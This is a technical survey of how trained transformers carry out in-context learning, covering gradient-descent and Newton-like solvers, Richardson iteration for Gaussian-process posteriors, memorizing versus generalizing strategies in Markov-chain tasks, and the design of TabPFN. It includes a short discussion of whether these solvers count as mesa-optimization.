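A network that runs enough steps of gradient descent on the right objective also ends up at the Bayesian answer, the posterior mean. When the weights have a Gaussian prior centered on zero and the labels contain no noise, that objective is squared error, because the posterior mean is the least-squares solution, or the smallest such solution when several fit equally well. If the labels are noisy, the objective also includes a penalty on large weights.

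### What training finds in regression networks

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, but von Oswald and colleagues found that training reaches them for a single layer of linear attention. They trained the layer on a stream of new regression tasks, each with ten examples and ten input dimensions. Apart from an arbitrary rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with a damped step, also reduced the error just as repeated gradient descent did, although the layer had run only once per task in training.

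This evidence is unusually direct, but a single linear attention layer has few alternatives to gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reaches a similar result for a preconditioned step, which is rescaled to suit the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to a one-step solution on sequences in which a fixed matrix turns each vector into the next. The proof requires a condition on the data, and without it the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

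Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. The predictions of their five-layer networks matched those of a gradient descent variant they call GD++. Before each step, GD++ multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ, where X holds the context inputs and γ is a tuned constant. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. But at this depth, averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, so the evidence for GD++ in the five-layer networks comes only from their outputs. The match was also looser in networks with softmax attention and the usual normalization layers.

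### Faster methods than gradient descent

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Second-order methods correct for this by estimating the inverse of the matrix that describes the variation. In one dimension, the task is to find 1/s for a known number s. The iterative Newton method replaces its current estimate m with 2m − sm², which squares the relative error. An error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. A gradient method that halves its error at each step would reach 0.06 after the same three steps.

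In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared Newton's method and gradient descent with a 12-layer transformer trained on linear regression with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new readout to each layer to get a prediction from it, then found the number of Newton or gradient steps that produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers advanced as far as hundreds of gradient steps.

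They then gave half of the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on evenly spread inputs. These results rule out the hypothesis that each layer of this network performs one plain gradient step.

Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. Their results do not establish that it runs Newton's method, since BFGS, another second-order method, fitted about as well. They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. By that construction, 12 layers would allow four iterations, not 21, so the trained network must reach its answer some other way. The evidence consists of similar outputs and newly fitted readouts, so it does not show which activations the later layers use.

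The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it appears. GD++ already corrects for uneven inputs, and Fu and colleagues cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues showing that a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of second-order methods. Model size may matter too. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) report in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that Akyürek and colleagues found behavior like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like exact least squares.

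The architecture also matters. The LSTMs that Fu and colleagues trained on the same task had much larger errors than the transformers, and their predictions did not improve from layer to layer. They also fitted recent examples better than earlier ones, as a method that processes each example once would.

#### Language models

Shen and colleagues argue against extending the gradient-descent account to language models. The regression networks were trained specifically to learn from examples in their context, while a language model acquires this ability from ordinary text. They compared LLaMA-7B's answers after reading a few labeled examples with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that the two methods assigned noticeably different probabilities to the next word. Reordering the examples also changed the in-context answers considerably, whereas a gradient step on the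 whole set does not depend on order. The in-context answers were more sensitive to order than even the answers from fine-tuning methods that do depend on it.

This is good evidence that reading examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against a small regression solver inside the model, because Shen and colleagues could only guess which weights such a solver would adjust. They also point out that the constructed weight matrices are almost entirely zeros, unlike LLaMA's. But only certain products of those matrices must match the construction, and a change of coordinates could hide the zeros.

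The objection about order does not apply to set-based PFNs. PFNs are also trained explicitly to learn from context, so they resemble the regression networks more than they resemble LLaMA. More recent work has moved toward the softmax attention that practical networks use. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which uses similarities between inputs.

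### Solving for a whole predictive distribution

The regression networks output a single best guess, while a PFN has to output a distribution. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, show how attention layers could compute one for Gaussian processes. In a Gaussian process, a kernel κ(x, x′) specifies how closely the prior ties the function's value at x to its value at x′. Let G be the matrix of kernel values between context points, k the list of kernel values between the query and each context point, Y the labels and σ² the variance of the noise. The posterior predictive distribution at the query is then a bell curve with

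mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y and

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Both formulas contain (G + σ²I)⁻¹v, with v = Y for the mean and v = k for the variance, so one solver can handle both. Kang and colleagues use Richardson iteration, a method from 1911. It keeps an estimate u at every context point and at the query, starts them all at zero and updates them with

u(x) ← (1 − ησ²)u(x) + η Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ)).

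The sum corrects the estimate at x using the remaining errors at the context points, giving more weight to points similar to x. The factor in front of u(x) shrinks the estimate toward zero, which keeps it from fitting noisy labels exactly.

With one context point labeled 1, a query at the same location, a kernel value of k = 1, σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.5, the update becomes u ← 0.875u + 0.5(1 − u), which simplifies to u ← 0.5 + 0.375u. The exact mean is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.375. Because k equals the label here, the same values of u also give the variance, which is 1.25 − u.

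| Steps | Estimated mean | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.6875 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.492 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.45 |

A network that stopped after two steps would put the mean too low and the variance too high.

In the construction, the first layer computes each context point's similarity to the query, which gives k. Each later layer performs one Richardson step for the mean and one for the variance in parallel. Attention computes the weighted sum of errors, and an extra linear connection that bypasses attention adds the pull toward zero.

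The final feed-forward block turns the two numbers into probabilities for the buckets of a PFN's output. For a bucket centered at b, it computes the score

(mean/variance)b − b²/(2 × variance),

and a softmax over all the buckets turns the scores into probabilities. With a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.45, a bucket centered at 0.8 gets a score of 0.71 and one centered at 0 gets a score of 0. If the buckets are equally wide, the first is therefore about twice as probable as the second, which is also the ratio of the bell curve's heights at those points.

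#### How the error falls with depth

Kang and colleagues prove that the solver's error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−(1 − ρ)L), where L is the number of layers and ρ is the factor by which each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error. In the example, ρ is 0.375. The total error also includes terms for the width of the buckets, the accuracy of the feed-forward block and the probability outside the buckets' range.

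They then trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 buckets. The distance from the exact distribution fell as either number grew. It fell roughly as a power law in depth, which is slower than an exponential. This can still be consistent with the theorem, because ρ differs between datasets, and an average of fast and slow exponentials can look like a power law over a limited range of depths.

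These experiments give little evidence about what an ordinary PFN would learn. Even in the freer version, the trained networks kept the construction's pattern of zero weights, so training mostly had to tune a solver whose basic structure was already in place. Kang and colleagues state that their proof does not imply that standard PFN training discovers the mechanism.

Another design borrows from Gaussian processes without building in a solver. *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Singh and Pareek, 2025) computes attention weights from the inputs alone, as a kernel does, and uses the labels only as values. This cut validation loss by more than half on problems with five and ten input dimensions, and let convolutional and recurrent PFNs perform about as well as transformers. The results show that the design suits the task, but averaging labels by similarity does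 not by itself solve the equations, and the improvement is not evidence that the networks iterate.

An experimenter could test for iteration more directly by changing an intermediate estimate, for instance by replacing the 0.6875 after the second step of the one-point example with 0.4. A solver would move to 0.65 at the next layer and continue toward 0.8, shrinking the inserted error by the same factor at each layer. A network that computed a fixed part of the answer at each layer would carry the inserted error through to the output.

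### Why normalization matters for longer contexts

Richardson iteration converges only if the step size is below 2/(λ + σ²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G. λ grows in proportion to the number of context points. Training fixes the step size in the network's weights, so a step size that works for small contexts can be too large for bigger ones.

Suppose the context contains four copies of the example's data point instead of one. The extra evidence raises the exact mean to 4/4.25, or about 0.94. With η still at 0.5, the update becomes u ← 2 − 1.125u, and the estimates are 0, 2, −0.25, 2.28, each further from the exact mean than the last.

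Dividing both parts of the correction by the sum of the kernel values, which is 4 here, solves the problem. The update becomes u ← 0.5 + 0.469u, and the estimates (0, 0.5, 0.73, 0.84, ...) converge to the same 0.94. Numerical analysts call this preconditioning. Attention can implement it by scaling its weights to sum to one, as softmax already does in ordinary transformers.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of normalization in 32-layer networks trained on contexts of 64 to 128 points. The error stayed stable on contexts from 40 to 200 points with normalization, but rose sharply outside the training range without it.

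Normalization keeps the iteration stable but does not make it fast. As the context grows, the equations for a smooth kernel become harder to solve. In theory, a depth proportional to the number of points is enough to keep the error fixed. Kang and colleagues do not claim that practical PFNs follow this rule, since their analysis assumes a single step size and a fixed kernel. In their experiments with trained networks, accuracy on long contexts improved with more layers and with a wider range of context sizes in training. With both held fixed, the error grew with context size.

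### Whether this is internal search

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, call such a process "mesa-optimization", the term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced for optimization that a trained network performs itself. They trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest task, a random matrix turned each vector into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had its own matrix, which the network had to infer from the context.

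Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the term fits because nobody built the procedure in, and because it fits a new model to each sequence by reducing a measurable error. With a single linear attention layer, the trained network took one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks appeared to combine gradient steps with an iterative correction for uneven inputs, and the version of this correction that the researchers derived is also a Richardson iteration. Linear probes recovered the corrected inputs better at each successive layer. As context length grew, the forecasts of a standard seven-layer transformer improved almost exactly as those from seven steps of the derived algorithm did, even though the algorithm's settings were tuned for accuracy and not to imitate the transformer.

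The account also explained why the networks learned less than optimally, without further training, from regression examples given as alternating inputs and labels. The first layer joined every vector to the one before it, so it also paired each label with the next, unrelated input. Ordinary least squares made a similar error when it used the same pairs.

The evidence is less complete for deep networks. In six-layer linear networks, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 with almost no loss in performance, but they found the resulting formula hard to match to their algorithm. They describe their result as a toy model and say more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

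There are two objections to the label. First, a Richardson step uses the errors at individual points to correct one estimate. It does not generate rival estimates, and no activation has to hold the total error being reduced, so the objective is implicit in the update rule. Second, the word "optimization" adds little here, because minimizing a squared error is mathematically the same as solving a set of linear equations, and few people would say that an equation solver searches.

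Part of the first objection would also rule out ordinary neural network training, which improves a single set of weights without comparing rivals, yet Hubinger and colleagues count such training as optimization. Under a broad reading of their definition, a network that descends a squared error over possible weights may also qualify. But none of these constructions generates candidates and uses their scores to decide the output, and the experiments give no sign of that kind of internal search. The procedure's only objective is to fit the context, so it is as harmless as a search for a coin's bias.

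Iterative solving is closer to explicit updating of the kind in which a set-based network refines its belief from layer to layer. Every layer uses the whole context, so the 0.6875 in the example is an intermediate result, not the correct forecast from part of the data.

The classification could change for richer priors. If the noise level or the kernel is unknown, the exact forecast is an average over several Gaussian processes, each weighted by how well it fits the context. Kang and colleagues suggest that separate attention heads could run the solver for each candidate process while another part of the network computes the weights, but they leave the full construction to future work. Such a network would hold distinct candidates whose weights determine its output, much like the grid of coin biases.

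## Memorized tasks versus general inference

Suppose that half the coins in training had a bias of 0.2 and half had a bias of 0.8, and that the context shows four heads in five tosses. A network that has stored the two biases only has to infer which kind of coin produced the tosses. The probability of this sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 for a 0.8 coin and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 for a 0.2 coin, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin. Averaging the two biases with 64 to 1 weights gives a probability of about 0.79 that the next toss is heads. A network that infers the bias from a uniform prior gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71.

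Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. Both apply Bayes' rule, but the memorizing predictor's prior covers only the tasks that occurred in training, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the full distribution those tasks came from. A predictor can therefore memorize tasks and still update its beliefs. With the two stored coins, each head multiplies the odds by four and each tail divides them by four, which is updating just as much as adding to a count is.

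The memorizing predictor forecasts better on the training coins. After four heads in five tosses, the generalizing predictor's forecast of 0.71 has an average log loss 0.015 nats higher. The advantage shrinks as the context grows. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the memorizing predictor forecasts 0.80 and the generalizing predictor 0.79. On a new coin, however, the memorizing predictor can be badly wrong even with a long context. If a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100, the odds favor the 0.8 coin by 256 to 1, so the memorizing predictor forecasts 0.80, while the generalizing predictor forecasts 0.52.

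The two predictors become harder to tell apart as the number of training tasks grows. If the training coins had nine biases, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, the memorizing forecast after four heads in five tosses would also be about 0.71.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

For any finite set of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, because it is the exact posterior predictive distribution for those tasks. A network that generalizes has therefore not reached the minimum loss. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of linear regression tasks, each defined by a weight vector, while holding the total number of training sequences fixed, and found that transformers generalize when the number of tasks is large enough.

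When trained on up to about 64 weight vectors, the network closely matched the memorizing predictor's error on its training tasks and could not solve new ones. When trained on many more, it solved new tasks and behaved like ridge regression, the general solution under a Gaussian prior. For small transformers, the threshold between these behaviors was about 2^11.5, or 2,900, weight vectors. Above it, the learning curves resembled those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

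Raventós and colleagues called the general behavior "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimal estimator for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object that the label depends on the choice of prior, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian if the prior is the distribution that the weight vectors came from.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) later found that further training can remove a network's ability to handle new items from context, an effect researchers now call transient generalization. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains and found four strategies instead of two.

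### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted a single account of which predictor appears and when. They trained transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks:

- Urns: each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. The generalizing predictor counts the balls so far and adds one imaginary ball of each type.
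- Linear regression: each task is a weight vector, and the labels are noisy.
- Classification: the network sees noisy copies of items with binary labels, then has to label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and recalls the item's label from training. The generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context.

In all three settings, after an initial period, the networks' forecasts were close to those of one of the two predictors or lay between them. More tasks favored generalizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks generalized first and memorized later.

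The proposed explanation treats training as Bayesian inference over the two predictors. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it needs a stored table of tasks. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is the extra loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks, K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and α, β and γ are constants to fit. The network's forecast should then average the two predictors' forecasts, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one. For the coin record, η = 0 would give a forecast of 0.75. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues used four programs to compress each predictor's code and the data it stores, and took the smallest file size.

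Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with training, so the network eventually switches to memorizing if that lowers the loss enough. Adding tasks delays the switch because the stored table gets larger and memorizing lowers the loss by less. At the switch, η is zero, so the training time before it is proportional to the complexity term raised to the power 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple that time.

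#### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 variants of the three settings, changing the context length, the task dimension and the width of the feed-forward layers. For each variant, they fitted the three constants to 80 percent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. The formula's forecasts matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. The predicted weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or higher with where the network's forecasts lay between the two predictors. Leaving out any of the constants worsened the fit.

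This is a strong result for a formula with three constants, but it has limits. The formula applies only after the initial period of training, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on sequences from training tasks. In three classification variants, they had to multiply the estimated complexity of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. The formula also describes only the network's outputs, and a network whose forecast equals a weighted average of two predictors need not contain both.

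The predicted delay in switching to memorizing was harder to confirm. Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the switch in the urn setting by extending training from 100,000 steps to 2 million for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The time before the switch did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two switches they observed came later than predicted. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorizing, which appeared in the fitted formula as a smaller penalty on complexity.

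Wurgaft and colleagues also say they refute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. In their regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the distance to the generalizing predictor kept shrinking, but the distance to the memorizing predictor apparently shrank faster, so in relative terms the networks were moving toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to memorize eventually, but the regression runs were too short to show it.

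### Four strategies on Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used the same task as Park and colleagues and traced the circuits behind each strategy. In a Markov chain, as in a hidden Markov process, the next state depends only on the current one, but here the network receives the states directly. Before training, they drew K ten-state chains at random and kept them fixed. They then trained a two-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next state in sequences of 256 states.

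A network may or may not rely on stored chains, and it can use the frequencies of single states or adjacent pairs. This gives four strategies, each with its own Bayesian predictor.

| Strategy | Evidence taken from the sequence | How it forecasts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | From those frequencies, ignoring the current state |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows the current one | From those frequencies |
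| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Infers the stored chain, then uses its transition probabilities |
| 2-Mem | How often each pair occurs | Infers the stored chain, then uses its transition probabilities |

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. State A has occurred four times in seven, so 1-Gen, which adds one imaginary occurrence of each of the ten states, gives it a probability of 5/17, or 0.29. This is its highest forecast, although A has never followed A. The 2-Gen predictor uses only the states that followed the earlier A's, which were B twice and C once. It gives B a probability of 3/13, or 0.23, C 2/13 and every other state 1/13. 2-Gen is optimal for chains outside the training set, while 2-Mem is optimal for the training chains and needs much less context. With 128 chains, 2-Mem is close to its best after about 100 states, and 2-Gen takes about 10,000 to become comparable.

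Every network started with 1-Gen. With few chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it also switched abruptly to 2-Gen, but later gradually shifted to 2-Mem and lost its ability to handle new chains.

#### The circuit behind generalization

To find which parts of a network mattered, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between its components. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the forecasts changed. They kept the connections that had a large effect, ablated all the others together, and then tried adding and removing single connections. These circuits kept much of the full network's performance. The generalizing circuits came from a network trained on 1,024 chains, and the memorizing circuits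 came from one trained on 32.

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head. The first attention layer copies into each position the state that came before it. In A B A C A B A, the second and sixth positions then hold "B, preceded by A" and the fourth holds "C, preceded by A". At the last position, where the current state is A, the second attention layer attends to positions whose preceding state was also A and averages the states there. The last feed-forward block turns this average, two parts B to one part C, into a forecast. In the trained network, the information about pairs also passed through the first feed-forward block, which an induction head does not strictly need.

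At each position, the induction head averages evidence from the whole context to get the frequencies that the forecast needs, without using stored chains or comparing hypotheses. On its own, this average is only approximately Bayesian, because it doesn't record the number of matches. Two B's in three matches and 200 in 300 give the same average, but the exact forecast for B is 0.23 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

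#### The circuit behind memorization

The 2-Mem circuit has the same first step, but its first feed-forward block then encodes each pair of neighboring states as a vector. The second attention layer attends broadly across the sequence and averages these vectors. The last feed-forward block decodes the average, together with the current state, into a forecast. Gibson and colleagues call this an encoder-pool-decoder circuit and call the average a task vector.

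Averaging works here because the log-likelihood of a sequence under a stored chain is a sum with one term for each pair of consecutive states, just as each toss of the stored coins raises or lowers the log odds. The encoding of each pair has to be nonlinear, because if it only added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would show how often each state occurred but not which states followed which.

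The best evidence for the circuit comes from activation patching. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced the task vector with one from a different chain. The network then forecast from the first sequence's current state using the second chain's transition probabilities. The same kind of patch worked on the 1-Mem circuit.

Linear decoders recovered the chain's identity from the task vector well when there were few chains relative to the network's width, but they did not recover the pair frequencies well. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector represents the posterior over stored chains. The patch replaced the whole vector, so it shows that the forecast depends on this information but does not show that the network holds a separate weight for each chain. For networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, patching still worked, but the traced circuit needed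 many more connections to perform well.

Only the memorizing network has a decodable belief about which task it is in, and changing that belief changes its forecasts. The generalizing network can forecast from frequencies alone. This is the opposite of what the word "memorized" might suggest.

### Two thresholds

In these experiments, a network formed an induction head only if it trained on more than about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this first threshold to a race between circuits. The network takes longer to learn to recognize chains when there are more of them, but the time it takes to form an induction head hardly depends on their number. Whichever circuit predicts well first gets more weight in the output, and therefore more of the training signal, which holds back the other.

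Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random starting points on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Two interventions supported this explanation. Making the network learn to attend to previous states more slowly, without changing its structure, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feed-forward block the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorizing, raised the threshold about tenfold.

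The first intervention is hard to explain by a pure trade-off between loss and complexity, because it changed which strategy the network learned without changing the predictors' loss or the length of their code. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could account for the effect only through its fitted constants. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, and Reddy is an author of both papers.

Gibson and colleagues also explain why the induction head appears suddenly. They analyzed a simplified transformer that depends mainly on two numbers, which measure how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer matches states. The loss is almost flat while both numbers are small. Two weak regularities in the data push them upward until the loss drops steeply. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps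 earlier. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity from the data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicts how the delay before this drop depends on sequence length, but that prediction failed for networks with rotary position encodings, which the main experiments used.

#### Networks that generalize first and memorize later

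Above the first threshold, a network generalizes but can still lower its training loss by memorizing. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the training loss took, after 2-Gen appeared, to fall below the lowest level that 2-Gen can reach. This time rose steeply with the number of chains. Extrapolating the trend suggests that it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, the second threshold, beyond which a network would never memorize. The share of chains that networks memorized also fell as the number of chains grew, and extrapolating that share to zero gives an estimate of about 5,000 chains. Both figures have to be extrapolated because the training loss keeps falling slowly, so a longer run might still end in memorizing.

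The second threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions, which is the number of possible pairs of states. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder's depth had little effect. The capacity limit therefore seems to lie more in retrieving the right transition probabilities than in recognizing the chain.

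With enough chains and a task vector of at least about 100 dimensions, the same stripped-down circuit could also generalize. It approached the 2-Gen predictor without an induction head, presumably by storing the pair frequencies in the vector. A pooled task vector alone is therefore not evidence that a network is memorizing.

### When every task is new

A PFN never sees the same task twice, as if it were trained on an unlimited number of chains, so storing individual tasks doesn't improve its predictions. This is true for networks of any size, whereas the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains are specific to one small architecture. With unlimited tasks, the memorizing and generalizing predictors are also the same, because the sample of tasks is equivalent to the prior. Storing tasks could help if a PFN were trained further on a fixed collection of real tables, because those tasks would repeat.

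A network trained on fresh tasks can still learn a shortcut. The 1-Gen strategy stores no chains and works equally well on old and new ones, but it ignores the order of the states. Gibson and colleagues found that networks with an unlimited supply of chains still used this strategy for a long time during training, and that one-layer transformers never learned the strategies based on pairs. A PFN could similarly learn how each column of a table relates to the label but miss the interactions between columns. The transformers described earlier that failed on polynomials made a comparable error, forecasting roughly as if the prior were simpler than it was.

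A network can also store typical tasks when exact tasks never repeat. Suppose that 99 percent of the training coins have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and the rest have a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the exact forecast is 0.52, because neither common coin could plausibly produce that result. A network that stored only the two common biases would forecast 0.80. Even with long contexts, this shortcut would raise the average loss by only about 0.0007 nats per toss, so training would do little to remove it.

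Average loss on new samples from the prior would hardly reveal a network that has memorized tasks. A better test is to compare its forecasts with exact Bayesian forecasts on tasks that the prior rarely produces. Tasks that the prior rules out are unsuitable because even the exact Bayesian forecast can be badly wrong on them.

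## What TabPFN is trained on and how it behaves

TabPFN, the best-known prior-fitted network, takes a table in which some rows have labels and, in one pass, outputs label probabilities for the rows that have none. Researchers can't compare its forecasts with exact Bayesian ones, as they can for networks that predict coins, Markov chains and linear regression. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists medical applications of TabPFN, from diagnosing strokes to predicting blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin.

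### Tables from random causal models

TabPFN's prior is a distribution over structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, and each variable is a function of the variables that point to it and some random noise. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that now develops TabPFN, describes how a program builds each training table:

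1. It chooses the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random graph of arrows.
3. For every row, it draws noise for each variable, fills in the variables without incoming arrows, and then follows the arrows to compute the rest.
4. It selects some variables as features and one as the target, and post-processes the result.

Suppose Z₁ is pure noise, Z₂ is 2Z₁ plus noise, and Z₃ is 1 if Z₁² is large and 0 otherwise. If the program selects Z₂ as the feature and Z₃ as the target, very low and very high values of the feature both tend to go with label 1. The network never receives Z₁, and the feature does not cause the label. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the functions in the real prior can be neural networks or decision trees, so relationships can be curved or have sudden jumps.

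TabPFN is then trained like any other PFN. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) reports that the first version, from 2022, was trained on about 10 million synthetic tables. The second version was trained on about 130 million.

Sampling from this prior is easy because the program needs only one graph at a time. Computing the exact posterior would require weighing every graph and every set of functions that could have produced the table, and averaging over all the hidden variables. With only ten variables, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible loop-free graphs. Researchers could still compare TabPFN's losses on fresh synthetic tables with those of other methods, but not with those of the exact posterior. Outsiders cannot make this comparison on version 2's training tables because, as Zhang and colleagues note, those tables are proprietary.

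The evidence therefore comes from TabPFN's behavior on simple data. That behavior may reflect approximate Bayesian inference under TabPFN's causal prior, or a well-tuned smoother, which predicts by averaging the labels of similar rows. Both can be true, since a Gaussian process's exact posterior mean is a weighted sum of labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs if the settings of the process are known. Under a richer prior, the labels should also affect which rows count as similar. For example, a column that turns out to be unrelated to the labels should stop affecting similarity.

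### How the versions read a table

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters | Rows compared through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million | One vector per row |
| 2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million | Vectors for cells |
| 2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 or 11 million | Vectors for groups of cells |
| 3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 at that length | 53 or 58 million | One vector per row |
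| 3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million | One vector per row |

The row and feature counts are the developers' own limits. Where the table gives two parameter counts, classification and regression use separate networks.

The first version of TabPFN represented each row as a single vector. Labeled rows attended to one another, and each unlabeled row attended only to the labeled ones. Version 2, published in *Nature*, represents each cell separately and alternates between attention across columns and attention across rows. In a table of patients, attention across columns lets the cell for a patient's blood pressure use the same patient's age, and attention across rows lets it use other patients' blood pressure. Alternating the two lets the network combine columns and then compare patients on the combination.

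*MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes this design as invariant to the order of rows and columns. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that this is only approximately true for columns, because version 2 marks their positions.

Using separate vectors for cells takes a lot of computation. Version 2.5 groups columns in threes, so a table with 300 columns needs attention across rows about 100 times in every layer. To handle a million rows, TabPFN-3 went back to comparing whole rows. It first summarizes how the values in each column are distributed, then compresses each row into one vector, and then compares the rows.

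TabPFN-3 also has a new final step for classification. Each unlabeled row attends to the labeled rows, and the forecast is the weighted average of their labels. If two sick patients get weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a healthy one gets 0.2, the probability of sickness is 0.8. Prior Labs calls this soft nearest-neighbor retrieval. The formula rules out very few forecasts, even though it looks like smoothing, because the weights come from vectors that already depend on the whole table. But it gives practically no probability to a class that is missing from the context, whereas the exact forecast for a coin under a uniform prior still gives tails a probability of 0.20 after three heads and no tails. The formula can be exactly Bayesian only if the prior guarantees that every class appears in the context.

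In May 2026, TabPFN-3 had the best single-pass result on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3's successor has since taken first place among 89 methods on TabArena, and first place overall on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark. On BeyondArena, well-tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows, on test data from later dates, and on groups absent from the training rows. These are the developer's own evaluations. The first place on TabArena belongs to a "Thinking" variant that uses extra computation on each forecast in an undisclosed way, so that result doesn't show what a single pass computes.

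### Simple patterns in one and two dimensions

McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, treated the first version of TabPFN as a black box and plotted its predictions for tiny datasets. One dataset had a red point at −1 and a green point at +1. With logistic regression, the probability of green would keep rising toward the right. TabPFN's predictions instead became less certain to the left of the red point and to the right of the green one. None of the simple distance rules McCarter tried reproduced the curve exactly. The rule that roughly matched its shape gives each point a score of one over the square root of its distance, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Under this rule, the probability of green is 0.65 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 3. A Gaussian process classifier can also become less certain far from the data, so this behavior fits both readings.

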